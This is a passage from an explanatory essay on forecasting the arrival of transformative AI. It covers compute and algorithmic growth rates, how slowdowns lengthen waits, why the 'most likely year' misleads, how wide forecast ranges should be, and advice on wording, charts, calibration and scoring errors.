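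| Efficiency of AI software (best guess) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The forecaster's middle rate of 0.6 is at the bottom of the measured range for training computation, to allow a little for the limits on longer training runs. The low rate of 0.3 is close to the growth in the world's AI computing power. The high rate of 0.9 is above any rate currently measured for hardware, so the forecaster should explain what would cause such fast growth.

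Company spending provides a rough check on the measured growth in computation for training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation every year, Anthropic's computation is growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. These rates are close to the measured range for training runs, although both companies also use their computers for experiments and serving customers.

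A forecast in effective compute also needs a rate of software progress, which is far less certain. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. The published estimates it reviews run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of ability is falling, and that rate may be faster than progress at the frontier.

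These figures also cover different things. The threefold estimate that many forecasters use comes from studies of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The tenfold guess includes later stages, such as training models to reason, and counts better data as software progress. If raw computation grows fivefold a year, a gap of 4 OOMs in effective compute takes 4 years to close when software improves twofold a year, 2.4 years at tenfold and 1.7 years at 50-fold. A forecaster who changes the software rate may also need to change the gap, so that both count the same improvements.

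Software and computation may not be independent either. In small training runs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can account for less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seems to come from designs that help more as runs get bigger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

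If this pattern holds at larger sizes, slower growth in computation would also slow the measured gains from software. A forecaster who models a slowdown should then lower both rates. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that.

### Letting growth slow

Suppose growth stays at 0.7 OOMs a year for four years and then falls to 0.2 OOMs (1.6-fold) a year. The first four years cover 2.8 OOMs of a 4-OOM gap, and the remaining 1.2 take another six years. The total is 10 years, compared with 5.7 if growth had stayed at 0.7 OOMs a year.

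| Gap | Growth stays at 0.7 OOMs a year | Growth falls to 0.2 after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 OOMs | 5.7 years | 10 years |
| 6 OOMs | 8.6 years | 20 years |

The slowdown doesn't change how long it takes to close a small gap, but it more than doubles the wait for a large one. Errors in the target also shift the forecast date more after the slowdown. An extra OOM adds 1.4 years while growth is fast and five once it slows.

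A rate of 0.2 OOMs a year is not especially pessimistic. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI computing power will slow from its historical 3.4-fold a year to 1.25-fold, or about 0.1 OOMs, by 2031. The main reason it gives is a shortage in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. However, the largest training run can grow faster than the world total for as long as its developer takes a rising share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre plans imply 2.5-fold yearly growth through 2027, compared with threefold between 2023 and 2025.

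Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same reasoning to the length of tasks AI can do. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and developers improve algorithms by spending computation on experiments. Slower growth in computation therefore reduces both sources of progress. Because horizons and computation both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, they derive a simple rule:

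**future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth**

Growth here means the rate on a log scale, so if computation gains half as many orders of magnitude each year, time horizons take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against computation on two log axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single shared slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less once the researchers corrected for how efficiently each model was trained. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

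They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the gap must be closed during the slow period, as in the 6-OOM row of the table above.

The projected dates already look too late. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate (down from seven), models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Growth in training computation has not sped up to match, so something else must have contributed. The forecasting model also assumes that computation, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a rapid feedback loop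 of AI improving its own software. The delay is still worth modelling, but a forecaster should also give that feedback loop some probability.

### Why the most likely year depends on the axis

If the nine waits in the first table are equally likely, their median is 6.7 years and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.64. A reasonable summary is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, with the same median and a slightly larger log standard deviation of 0.7. About two-thirds of its probability lies within a factor of two of the median.

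| Summary | Formula | Wait | Date, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | median × e^(−0.7²) | 4.1 years | early 2031 |
| Median | – | 6.7 years | mid-2033 |
| Mean | median × e^(0.7²/2) | 8.6 years | mid-2035 |

A reader could take any of the three for "the expected date", though they span four and a half years. People usually mean the peak when they say "the most likely year", but the chance of arrival by then is only 24 percent.

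The peak also moves if the forecaster draws the same distribution on a log axis, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. An ordinary chart divides time into equal intervals, and the year from 4 to 5 has a higher probability (10.7 percent) than the year from 6 to 7 (8.8 percent). A log axis divides time into equal ratios, so later intervals contain more years. The doubling from 4.7 to 9.5 years, centred on the median, has a 38 percent probability, compared with 30 percent for the doubling from 2.9 to 5.8 years, centred on the peak of the ordinary chart. On the log axis, the peak is at the median, 6.7 years.

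Quantiles avoid this problem. The median is 6.7 years whichever axis is used. The 10th percentile is 2.7 years, or autumn 2029, and the 90th is 16.4 years, or spring 2043. Quantiles can also account for the possibility that the event never happens. If the forecaster gives that a 10 percent chance and scales the other probabilities down to 90 percent in total, the median rises to 7.4 years, while the mean becomes infinite.

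According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Reporting only the most likely year makes him sound surer of an early date than he is. Many media outlets made this mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, when they treated its illustrative early story as a firm prediction.

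### How wide the range should be

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a distribution about as broad as Kokotajlo's. Well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of them have broad distributions too, including some known for predicting early dates. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years.

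Whether Ord's range is much broader than Kokotajlo's also depends on the axis. Kokotajlo's runs from about 1 year to at least 25, so Ord's is roughly four times as wide in years. But on a log axis the two ranges are nearly the same width, because the top of Ord's is 33 times the bottom and the top of Kokotajlo's is at least 25 times the bottom.

By that measure, the 80 percent range in the nine-date example is far too narrow, at only sixfold. It allows for errors in the gap and the rate but not for the possibility that computation is the wrong thing to count. Widening the range to 25-fold while keeping the median at 6.7 years would raise the mean from 8.6 to about 15 years but move the peak earlier, from 4.1 years to 1.4. A forecaster who became less certain would therefore have an earlier "most likely year", which is another reason not to report it.

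Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for a broad forecast if they are forecasting different events. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the forecast date by 69 years. Combining those answers would give a very broad distribution, but part of its width would come from the wording. A broad range is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's range would fit AI arriving in almost any year from 2029 to the 2120s. Forecasters should therefore show which assumptions produce the width.

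One critic accepted most of Ord's reasoning but objected to its practical conclusion. They gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. They still thought most people should work on early scenarios, which are more dangerous, and which are easier to plan for because less will have changed. Plans for an early date would also usually remain useful if AI came late.

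Ord agrees that society should prepare more for early arrival but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive before then at roughly one in five, so the book keeps most of its expected value.

The critic may be right about where people should put their effort, but that is a reason to plan around the early part of a distribution, not to report a narrower distribution. Someone can plan for 2029 because it would be the most dangerous date and still say that 2029 is unlikely.

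Sarma and colleagues also advise treating specific dates as tentative. They rate trends in computation and capital investment as high in robustness, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates as low. These ratings support publishing the growth rate separately from the date, since the growth rate is better established. However, the ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive.

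They also rate the shift toward earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models all show it. These methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. The review says elsewhere that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce the same error in several places.

The most useful request in the review is for conditional forecasts. An official who hears that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by some date learns nothing about how a policy would change that chance. If the forecast states the growth rate separately, the official can estimate how a policy would affect the timing. If a policy halved growth from 0.7 to 0.35 OOMs a year, for example, the wait for 4 OOMs would double from 5.7 to 11.4 years.

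### Rules for wording and charts

A forecaster should state the gap in OOMs together with a ratio and a time. Experiments on the unit effect suggest that "3 OOMs" looks smaller than "1,000 times", and a reader who sees both relies less on either. Reminding people of both units removed the effect in one experiment by Briers and colleagues, but nobody has tested this remedy on OOMs.

Doubling times are usually the best way to state a growth rate, since Schonger and Sele's students judged growth much more accurately from them than from percentages. They also make sources easier to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three sources' estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given result falls: by half every 8 months, about fourfold a year, and threefold a year. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7½ months, so the estimates are closer than they first appear.

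Finer units sound more exact, as Zhang and Schwarz found, so "about 4 OOMs, give or take 2" should not become "13.3 doublings".

Log axes need clear labels, because fewer than half of the participants in the COVID-19 experiments read values from them correctly. The chart can include a note that each main gridline is ten times the last, and labels at 2 and 5 can show that values between gridlines are not evenly spaced. For a forecast, the chart should also mark the range of dates when the trend could reach the target, so that readers don't have to extend the line.

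A chart of probabilities works better as a cumulative curve, which shows the chance of arrival by each date. The curve crosses 50 percent at the median whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic, and it has no peak to misread.

A forecast should omit "only" and "still" unless it gives the growth rate in the same sentence. With the rate, readers can check whether "only" is justified. The evidence for omitting these words is indirect, since it comes from terms like "high risk" and "low risk" in medical examples, but leaving them out does no harm.

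Here are two invented sentences about the forecast in the nine-date table. One makes the target sound near:

> We are only four orders of magnitude away from an AI that can do any remote job.

The other makes it sound far away:

> The largest training run still used just 0.01 percent of the computation that an AI needs to do any remote job.

They describe the same gap, so the same rewrite can replace both:

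> Training an AI that can do any remote job might take 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much computation as the largest known run, though this could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If training computation doubles every six months, closing the gap will take a little under seven years. Allowing for errors in both the gap and the doubling time, there is a 10 percent chance of reaching the target by autumn 2029, 50 percent by mid-2033 and 90 percent by spring 2043.

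This is too long for a headline or a conversation. When someone asked how to explain a distribution to friends, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The invented forecast gives a 13 percent chance of arrival before 2030 and an 83 percent chance before 2040. Those two figures fit in one sentence and still show that the date is uncertain.

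### Testing calibration on nearer gaps

Forecasters can't test their calibration on AGI, but they can test it on smaller gaps that close within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with records of who does well. A few questions of this kind follow from current figures:

| Quantity | From | To | Gap | Basis for the date | Implied date |
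|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 27 hours | 167 hours | 0.8 OOMs | Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| Largest AI data centre, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.5 million | 3.7 million | 0.4 OOMs | Expected size of Meta's Hyperion | January 2028 |
| Anthropic's quarterly spending on computation | $10 billion | $100 billion | 1 OOM | Fourfold yearly growth | Spring 2028 |

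For each question, the forecaster writes down the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 24 of the true dates in 30 questions should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the count will usually be between 20 and 28. A forecaster whose ranges contain the true date only half the time would get about 15. The questions shouldn't all depend on the same trend, because one surprise could then make most of the answers wrong.

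The forecaster must also count the milestones that AI hasn't reached. Scoring only those it has reached leaves out the slow ones and makes the forecasts look too late. It is better to set a closing date in advance and record every milestone not reached by then as "later than this date".

Dividing a gap by the growth rate has already produced a poor forecast for one small gap. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, training compute needed only one more doubling to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a forecaster might have expected a run of that size by December 2025. No known run had reached it by November 2026. Developers don't always disclose the size of a run, so a good forecasting question would also specify who has to publish the estimate.

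Forecasts of benchmark scores have erred in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues recount an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress. Scores on MATH, a test of math problems, were far higher than most forecasters had thought likely. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

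Sarma and colleagues suggest giving more weight to forecasters with good records, but they warn that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. Forecasts of near gaps test whether someone can judge a growth rate. They provide much less evidence about whether the person has chosen the right target, which for AGI could be off by several orders of magnitude.

### Scoring errors in years and in log years

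Someone who compares forecasts also has to choose a scale for the errors. The same misses can look quite different in years and as ratios:

| Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error in years | Error as a ratio | Error in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 18 years | 10 years | 8 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 25 years | 20 years | 5 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

If the event happens after 10 years, a forecast of 5 years is closer than a forecast of 18 when errors are measured in years, but further off when they are measured in OOMs. Years make sense if each year of error costs about the same, as it might for a government that has to pay for its preparations annually. OOMs are better for comparing skill across questions, since missing by a year is a large error for an event one year away and a tiny one for an event 30 years away. But they are too harsh just before an event, when predicting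 one week instead of two counts as a twofold error.

The choice of scale can also change which number a forecaster should report. A forecaster scored on squared error in years should report the mean of the lognormal forecast above, 8.6 years. If the error is measured in log years, the best answer is the median, 6.7 years. With absolute error, the median is best on either scale.

Forecasters who give a whole distribution can avoid the problem by using the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the actual date. Switching from years to log years multiplies every forecaster's density at that date by the same number, the length of the wait, so their ranking stays the same.

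How large a revision looks also depends on the scale. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. This shortened the wait by more than a third. Moving the AI Impacts survey's 2047 date by the same number of years would have shortened that wait by only about 7 percent.

When a median moves later, the range of dates usually gets wider, even if the forecaster has learned something. If the median of the lognormal forecast doubled to 13.4 years and the log standard deviation stayed at 0.7, the 80 percent range would grow from about 14 years to 27, but its width in OOMs would not change. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, growth in computation and human labour is slower further into the future, which spreads the late part of the forecast over even more years. That would widen the range on a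 log scale too.
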